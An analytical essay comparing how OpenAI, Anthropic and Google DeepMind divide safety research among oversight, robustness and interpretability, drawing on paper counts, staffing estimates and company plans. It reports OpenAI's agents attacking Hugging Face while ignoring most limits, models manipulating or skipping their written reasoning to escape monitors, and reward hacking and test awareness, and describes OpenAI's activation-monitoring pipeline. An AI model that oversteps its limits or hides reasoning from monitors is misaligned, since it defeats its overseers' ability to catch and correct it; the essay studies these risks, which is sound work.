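Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, introduced the study on the LessWrong forum. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said there that its data missed about half of the company's interpretability work. He named three missing papers and two blog posts that he thought were comparable to items counted for Anthropic. He added that two more papers would qualify if the study defined interpretability as loosely as human feedback, a category he said included basically any paper on aligning a model after its initial training.

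Delaney replied that most of these papers had turned up in neither search, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. The Anthropic items counted because Anthropic called them papers on its website. This rule is consistent, but it makes the result depend on what each company chooses to call a paper.

Adding all seven items Conmy found missing would raise interpretability from 24% to 30%, but feedback would still be first with 36%. Leaving them out does make Google DeepMind look less interested in interpretability than it was. Conmy's complaint that the feedback category is too broad is more serious, because splitting it could easily put interpretability first.

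Ryan Greenblatt wrote in the same discussion that counting papers was not a good strategy at all. He thought research outside the companies had probably produced more safety progress than research inside them. Stein-Perlman called the method crude because it ignores the quality of the papers, but also called it the state of the art for comparing companies' safety research, perhaps supplemented by asking friends for their impressions.

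### Work that companies don't publish

Delaney and colleagues think robustness research may be especially likely to stay unpublished, because a company that explains how its defences work may help attackers get past them. Interpretability research carries less of this risk. They conclude that companies may neglect robustness less than the number of papers suggests.

They do not estimate how much secrecy reduces the publication of robustness research, but the counts show how large the reduction would have to be to hide equal effort. If every project takes the same effort, robustness received as much effort as feedback only if a robustness project was about a third as likely as a feedback project to end in a public paper (10/31 ≈ 0.32). That is conceivable for research on attacks, but nobody has measured it. Anthropic has since published a good deal about its Constitutional Classifiers, including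 how testers got past them, so it evidently does not always keep such work secret.

A count of papers gives every project the same weight, however much effort it took. The first Constitutional Classifiers paper, which involved thousands of hours of outside testing, would add one to the robustness count, and so would a short theoretical note.

A count of zero may not mean that nobody is working on a topic. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, the study of risks from AI systems interacting with one another. Yet DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had published a set of cooperation tests called Melting Pot. The search missed some of this work because titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contain none of the expected keywords.

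The companies may be publishing less of their research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They found some evidence of a general fall in publication between 2023 and 2024, which was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If papers in one field are easier to hold back than papers in another, a change in publication policy could alter the mix of published papers even if no researchers changed fields.

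### Papers at the main conferences

The largest count covers the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A tracker released in July 2026 used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety research and assigned each to one of 17 topics. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

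Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the conferences from 2020 to 2022, at about the time OpenAI said it was doing too little robustness work. Robustness also led in Toner and Acharya's count. Interpretability overtook it at the conferences in 2023. The earlier lead was based on few papers, since the tracker found only 105 on safety from those three years. About 91% of its safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals below mostly describe that period.

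| Grouping | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming | 584 | 25% |
| Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | 783 | 34% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Scalable oversight and alignment training | 621 | 27% |

There are more papers on robustness than on oversight, whether both fields are defined narrowly or both broadly. The narrow counts are 298 papers on adversarial robustness and 164 on scalable oversight. The broad counts are 783 papers in the robustness group and 621 on oversight and alignment training. Comparing a narrow count of one field with a broad count of the other can make robustness look neglected, with less than half as many papers as oversight (298 to 621), or the opposite, with nearly five times as many (783 to 164).

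Interpretability is the largest single topic, and more than a quarter of conference safety papers are about it, however the other topics are grouped. This makes it harder to portray as neglected. At most, one could object that the label covers work that varies widely in how useful it is to an evaluator, from reverse engineering to simple probes.

The broad robustness group seems right for counting work that protects users and the public from a deployed model, because attacks, defences and filters all serve that purpose. It fits much less well for counting work on whether evaluators can withstand the models they train, because none of the 17 topics is reward hacking or the robustness of evaluators. Papers on those subjects must be spread among the 17 topics, and many may be classed under alignment training.

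A keyword search by Strauss and colleagues gives a rough idea of how small that literature was. They searched titles and abstracts for mentions of reward hacking, sycophancy, persuasion or addictive behaviour, and divided each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies produced the equivalent of 6 such papers out of 1,527 on generative AI, and the universities 16 out of 3,578. The search would have missed a paper that used only the word "over-optimisation", so the true numbers are higher, but they would have to be many times higher to rival any of the large topics.

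The definition of "safety" affects a count even more than the way papers are grouped within it. The tracker has 298 papers on adversarial robustness in eight years, whereas Toner and Acharya found 4,406 in one group by early 2022. Their map covered far more than the tracker's three conferences, but the tracker also aimed to count only safety research concerned with frontier models and misalignment, which presumably excludes most work on image classifiers. Other counts use different definitions. Under robustness, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) groups 131 papers on adversarial training with 217 on out-of-distribution generalisation, or how well models cope with unfamiliar data, though much of that work involves no adversary.

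The tracker's makers concede that the boundaries are fuzzy and warn that accepted conference papers leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers are about control, which seeks to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, and only 5 are about deliberately building misaligned models to study. These low counts reflect where those researchers publish more than how many of them there are.

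Conference papers also show little about the three companies' choices. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Together that is at most about a tenth of the total, since some papers may have authors from more than one of the companies. Most of the recent growth has come from people with no visible tie to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2026 the tracker found such a tie for only 150 of the 954 papers it could check.

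Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability suits universities because researchers can improve its methods without the largest models and can easily publish the results. So although the field leads at conferences, a company may still have too few interpretability researchers to examine its unreleased models. University teams can't do that work if they have no access to those models.

### Safety as a share of each company's output

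*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), by Lennart Finke, examines how much of three companies' research concerns safety at all, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the share had changed.

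The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output alone might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the count left out a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. A reader listed more than a dozen missing posts, including ones on lie detection and auditing. The main blog's safety share could have fallen as the separate site grew, even while the company's safety research expanded. Finke himself suggests that the share may have fallen simply because the people who build products such as Claude Code have become more vocal.

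Comparing the companies is also difficult because Google DeepMind's index includes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. All three companies keep most research that improves their leading models private, so outsiders can't know what share of their total research is about safety. Finke acknowledges that papers in an index differ from posts on a company's front page, and treats Google DeepMind's figure as the closest of the three to the real share of researchers' time. The count also doesn't divide safety into fields, so even a perfect version would not show whether Anthropic had moved people out of interpretability or out of oversight.

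Counting citations instead of papers would give more weight to influential work, but a single missing paper can distort the totals. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations for its research on generative AI. Their data appear to omit the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which alone has about 13,000 citations and is the most influential publication on the method that OpenAI built its whole alignment plan around.

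### People, computing and money

Headcounts would be better evidence, but the available ones are rough. An estimate from September 2025 puts the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff at 68 active technical safety organisations, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It relied on an AI search tool to find organisations and on guesses from their websites for staff numbers, and it lists one organisation twice.

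The estimate also gives each organisation a single category. It counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, although the company also works on oversight, auditing and classifiers. They are a third of the 122 people in that category, and without them interpretability's share of the 620 would fall from about 20% to 13%. The estimate puts scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and jailbreaks in one miscellaneous category, so it doesn't show how many people work on each.

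The estimated size of oversight research depends heavily on who counts as an alignment researcher. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that between 2 and 20 full-time equivalents work on weak-to-strong generalisation. It suggests that more than 500 work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by optimising their outputs, mostly in the teams that turn raw models into products. If those people count as alignment researchers, training on feedback is much larger than everything else. Counting them as product engineers instead may leave oversight research as quite a small field.

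The review also shows that the number of papers on a topic is only loosely related to the number of people working on it. It lists 18 publications from 2025 under iterative alignment and 44 under sparse coding, the line of interpretability research that includes sparse autoencoders. The lists are selective, but it is hard to believe that sparse coding employed more than 500 people. Product teams have less reason to write papers, so a count of papers understates their work.

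There seem to be no public figures for how much computing each field uses. This is a serious gap, because the fields probably differ more in computing than in staff. A developer may run a monitor on every conversation and an auditing model on thousands of scenarios, while a small interpretability team studies activations from one model. A single large reinforcement-learning run could use more computing than all of these, and whether it counts as alignment or ordinary product development again depends on the definition.

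Funding figures are almost as scarce. In the conference tracker, 120 safety papers credit the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most often credited, but a credit doesn't show how large the grant was or which field it was meant to support. According to Delaney and colleagues, the British government's research agency ARIA has put £59 million behind AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, which is one of the few sums tied to a particular approach. Despite this funding, ARIA counts as only one full-time equivalent in the 2025 headcount.

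## How have OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their priorities?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published plans that cover oversight, robustness and interpretability. None of the plans included a budget for each field, so the best guide to the companies' priorities is what later happened to their teams and computing resources.

### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

When OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it was underinvested in interpretability, the people who had led that work had already left to found Anthropic. Its next plan, in July 2023, tried to repair both of the gaps it had conceded. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and then its chief scientist. They had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. As in 2022, they meant to do it by building an automated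 alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The work had three parts:

- Training the system, using scalable oversight and research on how models generalise from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't.
- Checking the result, with automated searches for problematic behaviour (which OpenAI called robustness) and for problematic internals (automated interpretability).
- Testing the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

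On paper, OpenAI went from admitting that robustness and interpretability were a weakness to making them a stage of its plan in less than a year. Their main role was still to check what oversight had produced. Leike wrote in an online discussion that he expected to rely heavily on scalable oversight, though he also called interpretability and adversarial testing core pieces. The 2023 plan addressed only part of the robustness problem, because adversarial testing can leave a reward model as fragile as before.

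Leike told Filan that the tasks to automate fell into two groups. One was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as running experiments, which he expected the rest of the industry to automate anyway. The other was deciding what to work on, such as which experiment would improve oversight or how to make progress in interpretability. He wanted his team to concentrate on the second group because experts still disagreed about the most promising directions. To multiply research output a hundredfold, the system would have to do about 99% of the work.

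He also argued that automation would help alignment more than it helped work on making AI more capable, because far fewer people worked on alignment. This is true if both groups gain the same number of AI workers, but if both become ten times as productive, the ratio between them stays the same. In practice, the number of AI workers each group gets depends on its computing power, as Leike recognised when he said that recruiting AI only takes buying more chips. Replacing researchers with computing therefore required a lot of computing power, which OpenAI promised to provide.

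### What happened to the 20%

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, Kahn reported that the team had never received anything close to this (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). About six people familiar with the team's work told him that it got its computing power through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets.

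One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the rest in the last. OpenAI had also tied the promise to the computing it had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of its total as the company grew. If the team had received 5% of that amount every year while OpenAI's total computing doubled annually, the team's share of the total would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. Leike told Filan that the computing would go to the team, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence, so work elsewhere in OpenAI might have counted.

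According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker article of April 2026 put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. This roughly fits a reading of the promise in which the computing power would come as late as possible in the four years, so OpenAI could perhaps have argued in early 2024 that it still had time to deliver. But it disbanded the team that May, about ten months into the period.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, mostly because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Five said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but another said the team had been short of computing from the beginning. Sutskever had been the only member influential enough to win it a share of computing, and he never returned to work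 after the dispute.

Leike, however, criticised OpenAI under his own name, writing when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The Decoder reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. His account supports the claim of a shortage but doesn't confirm its size. None of the sources broke the shortage down by field. The team did publish its study of weak-to-strong generalisation, but one source said that a lack of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas, without specifying whether those ideas were about oversight.

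OpenAI reassigned the about 25 people who remained on the team when it ended. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it was moving them into its wider research organisation. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model is more likely to change how they train it, but she loses a separate budget and a manager whose job is to defend it. Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

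Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by describing a different approach, which put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to make later ones safe.

### OpenAI's 2025 principles

OpenAI turned that preference into a general argument in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is gradual, experience with the current model is the best preparation for the next one. This makes tools for faults that nobody has seen yet harder to justify than work on faults that developers can already observe.

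OpenAI gave robustness a fairly prominent place. It listed training models to withstand adversarial inputs as one of several layers of protection, and proposed devoting computing power directly to robustness and to understanding worst-case behaviour. It also suggested keeping the reward model strong relative to the model being trained, which is the closest its general statements come to addressing over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models were harder to over-optimise, so OpenAI could pursue this idea largely by building larger ones.

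OpenAI's principles also included scalable oversight, but not interpretability. OpenAI wrote that it wanted "transparent, auditable, and steerable models", and proposed to get them by writing explicit policies into the training process. The omission does not prove that interpretability work had stopped, but it was a clear demotion from the 2023 plan, where examining a model's internals was half of how OpenAI intended to check its work.

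### OpenAI's bet on written reasoning

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind* that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will generalise from its training to new situations. He considered the ability to test alignment methods arguably more important, for now, than the methods themselves. OpenAI's "primary bet" for such testing had been to monitor models' written reasoning.

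OpenAI's bet on monitoring a model's reasoning depends on its rule against grading that reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. More of the model's ability would also come from reasoning that people can read, so the monitor would cover the fastest-growing part of that ability. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users in 2024 mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

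This gave OpenAI a way to look behind a model's answers without having to decode its activations, which probably made interpretability seem less urgent. But Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on it less and less, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
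- Newer models can do much more without writing any reasoning at all.

He hoped to make written reasoning easier to monitor again and to combine it with monitors that have direct access to a model's internals. He did not propose a return to reverse engineering, and compared the study of neural networks to neuroscience, which explains small mechanisms but cannot fully describe the whole brain. If his account is right, OpenAI managed with little interpretability while it could monitor written reasoning well, and it needs more now because that reasoning is getting harder to monitor.

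Pachocki was also worried about robustness in a broad sense. He described two ways of training a model to behave well. Developers can reward good behaviour, usually with an AI judge applying written principles, but this works reliably only in situations that resemble the training. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a limit on deceiving people but ignored other limits. Developers can also build on the good behaviour that a model has absorbed from its original training text, but this can fail when later training rewards the model for achieving very hard objectives, because the model learns to adapt its apparently decent reasoning to serve the goal.

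Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described the essay as part of a debate inside OpenAI about how fast to go. But Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, which he saw as the only way to stay at the frontier. He said OpenAI was not doing more to improve its models at mathematics research because work on self-improving AI and on automating alignment research was urgent.

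On the day he published it, OpenAI reported that each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the work that researchers handed to agents. The industry had automated the engineering, as Leike expected in 2023, but had made much less progress on automating the choice of research directions, which he had wanted Superalignment to tackle.

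### Spending after the Hugging Face attack

The attack changed OpenAI's behaviour as well as its plans. In August, OpenAI said that it had slowed scaling to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also moved research to more secure systems, which took a lot of engineering time and delayed other work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

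In OpenAI's new monitoring system, activation classifiers check every word or word fragment a model produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use and any reasoning they can see. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors.

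This is one of the few public figures for how much computing any of the three companies uses to run a tool related to interpretability. It does not include research on better tools. The 20% is a share of the computing used by the monitored work, so it is not comparable to the 20% promised to Superalignment. If the monitored work made up a tenth of OpenAI's total computing, monitoring would take about 2% of the total. The figure also covers the automated investigators, which may well account for most of it, since Anthropic's experience with its Constitutional Classifiers suggests that reading activations takes little computing.

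There is less evidence about OpenAI's research. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* mentions rising investment in alignment but gives no amount. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of the company, planned to give away at least $1 billion in 2026. That money also has to cover medicine, employment and community programmes, and the part for "AI resilience" includes child safety and preparation for biological threats. In 2024 the foundation gave away about $7.6 million, including a $950,000 grant to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research. Such grants may help the field, but they don't put more researchers inside OpenAI, where the unreleased models are.

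On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, built around alignment training, containment and monitoring. It presented them as steps towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists several proposals that would make evaluators harder to fool, such as having people and AI agents check training tasks for loopholes and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test. OpenAI also recommended tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, and setting levels of awareness at which a run must stop.

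The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced them and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slowed its releases. OpenAI is the only source for the length of these delays, but it did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the new rules evidently have some effect.

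OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside groups to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so it is giving OpenAI some of the expertise the company lacked in 2022.

OpenAI has done more to close its gap in robustness than its gap in interpretability. Its staff now attack their own sandboxes with their strongest models, and the September guidelines deal directly with reward hacking. But OpenAI has not said how many people work on making reward models and AI judges hard to exploit. The failure of GPT-6.1 Astra, if rewards for persistence did cause it, suggests that more work on this would help. OpenAI has returned to interpretability mostly as a way to monitor models. This is useful for catching known kinds of misconduct, but it falls well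 short of the 2023 idea that OpenAI would inspect the internals of an automated researcher before trusting it.

### Anthropic's portfolio

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, so it would spread its research over a range of possibilities. In an optimistic scenario, methods much like today's are enough. In an intermediate one, alignment takes a great deal of further work, and in a pessimistic one it may be impossible. The research that most excited the company included mechanistic interpretability and scaling supervision, its version of scalable oversight.

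An Anthropic researcher said in an online discussion that opinions inside the company varied widely, but on average gave the scenarios roughly equal odds. At that time, the company's research leaned towards the optimistic end because progress there was easiest. The researcher described interpretability as a deliberate exception, a "high-risk, high-reward bet" for the pessimistic scenario, where simple safety methods appear to work and then fail. It might not succeed in time, but if it did, it could reveal the danger and provide evidence strong enough to persuade the rest of the world.

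The right mix of research depends heavily on how likely each scenario is. The researcher's example was work that raises the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30% in an easier scenario. An interpretability project might, for illustration, have a one-in-ten chance of working, and success might raise the chance of a good outcome in the pessimistic scenario from 5% to 50%. If each scenario has a probability of one third, the first project adds about 3.3 percentage points to the overall chance of a good outcome and the interpretability project adds 1.5. If the easier scenario has a probability of 10% and the pessimistic one 80%, the first project adds 1 point and the interpretability project adds 3.6. Two laboratories that agree about every experiment described so far could therefore divide their researchers very differently because they assign the scenarios different probabilities.

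The researcher also gave a reason for doing the easy work first that holds in every scenario. Simple methods have to be built before anyone can find out whether they fail in subtle ways. Without a model trained thoroughly on human feedback to examine, interpretability researchers would have to guess what a superficially aligned model looks like inside.

One critic in the discussion pointed out that Anthropic can divide its research between the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, but it can't both scale up and hold back. Building larger models quickly is fairly safe and teaches researchers a lot in the optimistic scenario, but it is among the most dangerous things a company could do in the pessimistic one. The critic would have preferred Anthropic to stop scaling until it could explain how GPT-4's abilities had emerged from GPT-3's. This is a strong objection to Anthropic's strategy as a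 whole, but not to using the portfolio to divide researchers. If anything, it would favour assigning more of them to interpretability.

Anthropic has kept interpretability in its own team, separate from the Alignment Science team that works on oversight and auditing. Interpretability researchers examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A separate team can protect slow research from more urgent work, and slow research at OpenAI lost that protection when the company disbanded its Superalignment team. Such a team still needs a leader who can secure computing power for it.

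In 2025, Anthropic published a list of research directions that it hoped others would take up. Members of the Alignment Science team had each described problems they thought important. For many of these, the company said, it did not have the capacity to invest itself. The list includes problems from all three fields:

- In oversight, training on easy tasks where people can supply reliable labels, then finding out how well the model does on harder ones.
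- In robustness, defences that adapt to what an attacker has already tried, and tests of how much real harm a jailbreak makes possible.
- In the study of what models are "thinking", checks on whether written reasoning can be taken at face value, which Anthropic called important but underexplored.

Another suggestion was anomaly detection. An ordinary monitor learns from examples of known misconduct, while an anomaly detector flags any computation that looks unusual, which might help with kinds of failure nobody has thought of. A more ambitious version would look for inputs that a strong model understands and a weaker one doesn't. Anthropic knew of no work on this version.

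The list compiles individual researchers' suggestions, so it is weak evidence of how many people Anthropic had in each area. Still, the company was short of capacity in both oversight and robustness, which weakens the case for developers moving people from one to the other.

In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in its largest known transfer of staff. An outside estimate from the year before put its whole technical safety staff at about 40, though that is probably too low. Security limits the damage that a misaligned model or a thief could do, and reliability and privacy matter to customers, but none of this is research on evaluators or on a model's internal workings. The transfer does show that a large developer can reassign this many engineers when it considers a problem urgent.

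### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind published its fullest plan in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on misuse by people and on misalignment. It sets aside honest mistakes and harms that arise from interactions among many people and systems. To address misalignment, it proposes that the developer first try to build an aligned model, then add monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the model turns out to be misaligned.

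The first line of defence depends on amplified oversight, Google DeepMind's term for scalable oversight. It aims to come as close as possible to the judgement a person would reach if they had unlimited time and fully understood why the AI produced its output. Debate is one way to do this. Because people can judge only a small fraction of what a model does, amplified oversight is combined with robust training, which aims to make the model behave well even in situations where it received no feedback.

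So robustness is close to the centre of this plan, unlike in OpenAI's 2022 plan. But the term covers more than resistance to attackers. A model could behave well in unfamiliar situations even if its reward model were easy to exploit, in which case it would have generalised reliably from a faulty score.

Shah and colleagues gave interpretability a supporting role, grouping it with methods for estimating a model's uncertainty and safer ways of designing AI systems, all of which could improve both lines of defence. For example, it might help a human judge see why a model gave an answer, or help a monitor notice that a model was pretending to cooperate. Valuing interpretability by how much it improves other things fits the interpretability team's later decision to judge its projects by measurable usefulness and to give up on near-complete reverse engineering.

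Google DeepMind did not say how many staff or how much computing the plan would get. The clearest evidence of how it allocates resources is that it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders and moved the effort to other interpretability research.

### Comparing the three

| Company | What it said it would prioritise | Place of robustness and interpretability | Evidence of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
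| OpenAI | Oversight and an automated alignment researcher; since August 2026, also monitoring and containment | Both in the 2023 plan; only robustness in the 2025 principles; activation monitoring since 2026 | Superalignment reportedly got far less than the promised 20%; monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers |
| Anthropic | A portfolio for easy, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios | Interpretability as a long-term bet with its own team; robustness among the areas where it wanted outside help | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy; no division by field |
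| Google DeepMind | Amplified oversight and robust training, backed by monitoring and access control | Robust training central; interpretability in support | No public figures; less work on sparse autoencoders |

Scalable oversight is an established part of all three companies' plans. They differ most on interpretability, partly because they want different things from it. Anthropic hoped to use it to detect when the other methods had failed, which could justify years of work with few results. Google DeepMind wanted it to help its evaluators and monitors, so poor results on practical tasks were a good reason to change direction. OpenAI could rely on its models' written reasoning and seems to have felt less need for either use of interpretability until that approach began to fail.

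The companies also changed course for different reasons. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after its own experiments gave poor results, which are evidence of how productive that work was. OpenAI expanded monitoring after its agents attacked another company. The attack showed that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards, but it did not show that an additional researcher would be more useful working on monitoring than on making the training signal harder to exploit.

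## How could one tell that a field gets too little effort?

A field gets too little effort if one more researcher would reduce risk more there than in the field she would leave. This depends on what the next researcher could contribute, not on the value of the field as a whole. Oversight could be the most important of the three fields and still have enough people if someone is already working on each of its best projects. Robustness is plainly unsolved, but it would be a poor place for the next researcher if nobody knew what she should try.

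### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charitable funders and career advisers often split marginal value into three ratios:

- Importance is the risk removed for each share of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the share solved for each percentage increase in effort.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort that one more researcher brings.

The risk removed by an extra researcher is the product of three factors: how much solving the field's whole problem would reduce the risk, how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and how large a percentage increase one researcher adds. Suppose that solving the whole problem would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that 10% more effort would solve 1% of it. In a field of 20 people, one more researcher is a 5% increase, which would solve 0.5% of the problem and remove 0.01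 percentage points of risk. In a field of 200, one more researcher would remove a tenth as much.

The career advice charity 80,000 Hours defines tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests 10–100% where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow. Tractability can therefore vary far more than the sizes of the three fields do, at least when size is measured by the companies' papers.

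A small field is not always a good place for another researcher. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that, even with diminishing returns, extra funding does not necessarily achieve more in fields that have less of it. A field may be small because its good ideas ran out early. Returns can also increase at first. For example, a complete account of how a network works might be very valuable and half an account nearly useless, so the tenth person working on it could add more than the first.

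### A worked allocation

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in a series of posts on prioritising research that the expected benefit of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. For example, if a problem is equally likely to need 10–20, 20–40 or 40–80 years of work, each doubling of effort has the same chance of solving it.

If the fields' benefits simply add up, the total is

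w₁ log r₁ + w₂ log r₂ + w₃ log r₃,

where r is the effort in a field and w is its weight, which reflects how much a doubling of effort there is worth. The next unit of effort in a field adds w/r. A division of effort is optimal when w/r is the same in all three fields, since moving effort would then gain nothing.

If effort (r) is measured by the 2024 count of company papers, it is 31 for human feedback, 19 for interpretability and 10 for robustness. This split is optimal only if the fields' relative importance is about 52:32:17. If all three were equally important, the next unit of effort would be worth 3.1 times as much in robustness as in human feedback.

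| Importance (feedback : interpretability : robustness) | Best split of the 60 papers | Next unit in interpretability (feedback = 1) | Next unit in robustness (feedback = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52:32:17 | 31, 19, 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1:1:1 | 20, 20, 20 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 2:1:1 | 30, 15, 15 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 4:1:1 | 40, 10, 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Someone who thinks feedback is twice as important as each of the other two areas would conclude that robustness has too few people and interpretability slightly too many. If they thought it four times as important, they would conclude that feedback is short of people. The advantage of robustness also shrinks quickly as effort moves to it. If all three areas are weighted equally, moving five papers' worth of work from feedback to robustness would cut the ratio from 3.1 to 1.7.

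The formula leaves out any dependence between the fields. Suppose instead that every safety problem has to pass through all three fields in turn, and that each field's speed is proportional to its effort. The time per problem is then proportional to

1/31 + 1/19 + 1/10,

and robustness accounts for more than half of it. A little extra effort there would save 9.6 times as much time as the same effort in feedback. In the extreme case, where only the weakest field counts, extra work on feedback would achieve nothing until robustness had caught up.

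However, the smallest field is not necessarily the weakest. If oversight needs four times as much work as robustness to reach the same standard, its 31 papers are equivalent to fewer than eight robustness papers, which makes oversight the weakest field. Nobody has measured how much work each field needs, so these calculations are only an illustration, but they show that two people can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same paper counts.

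### What companies gain from each field

Companies choose research partly for reasons other than reducing risk. Delaney and colleagues, who produced the 2024 count, also considered whether each kind of research makes a company's products more useful, improves its reputation or helps it comply with regulation.

Work on human feedback does well on all three. RLHF quickly makes a chatbot much more helpful and less likely to offend users or give illegal advice. Debate and other speculative methods of oversight are too undeveloped to improve a product, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on RLHF and closely related methods. A company could therefore publish more on feedback than on anything else and still have too few people working on how to evaluate what humans can't judge unaided.

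Companies have mixed incentives to work on interpretability. Customers rarely notice progress, though it impresses the researchers a company wants to hire. Understanding a model better may eventually make it easier to improve, but nobody knows how. If governments require AI systems to explain their decisions, a company that leads in interpretability will benefit. But a company might also fear that progress would encourage governments to write such rules sooner.

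Robustness has clearer commercial value. Microsoft was embarrassed when "Sydney", an alter ego of its Bing chatbot, threatened users, and nobody will buy a surgical robot that behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. But robustness can reduce a system's best performance, which FAR.AI's researchers called a "robustness tax". In 2022, a leading defence for image classifiers scored 84% on ordinary pictures, a level that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. Companies have good reason to pay for robustness in products that customers and attackers can reach, but less reason to pay for it in a reward model that nobody outside the company sees, unless its errors show up in the product.

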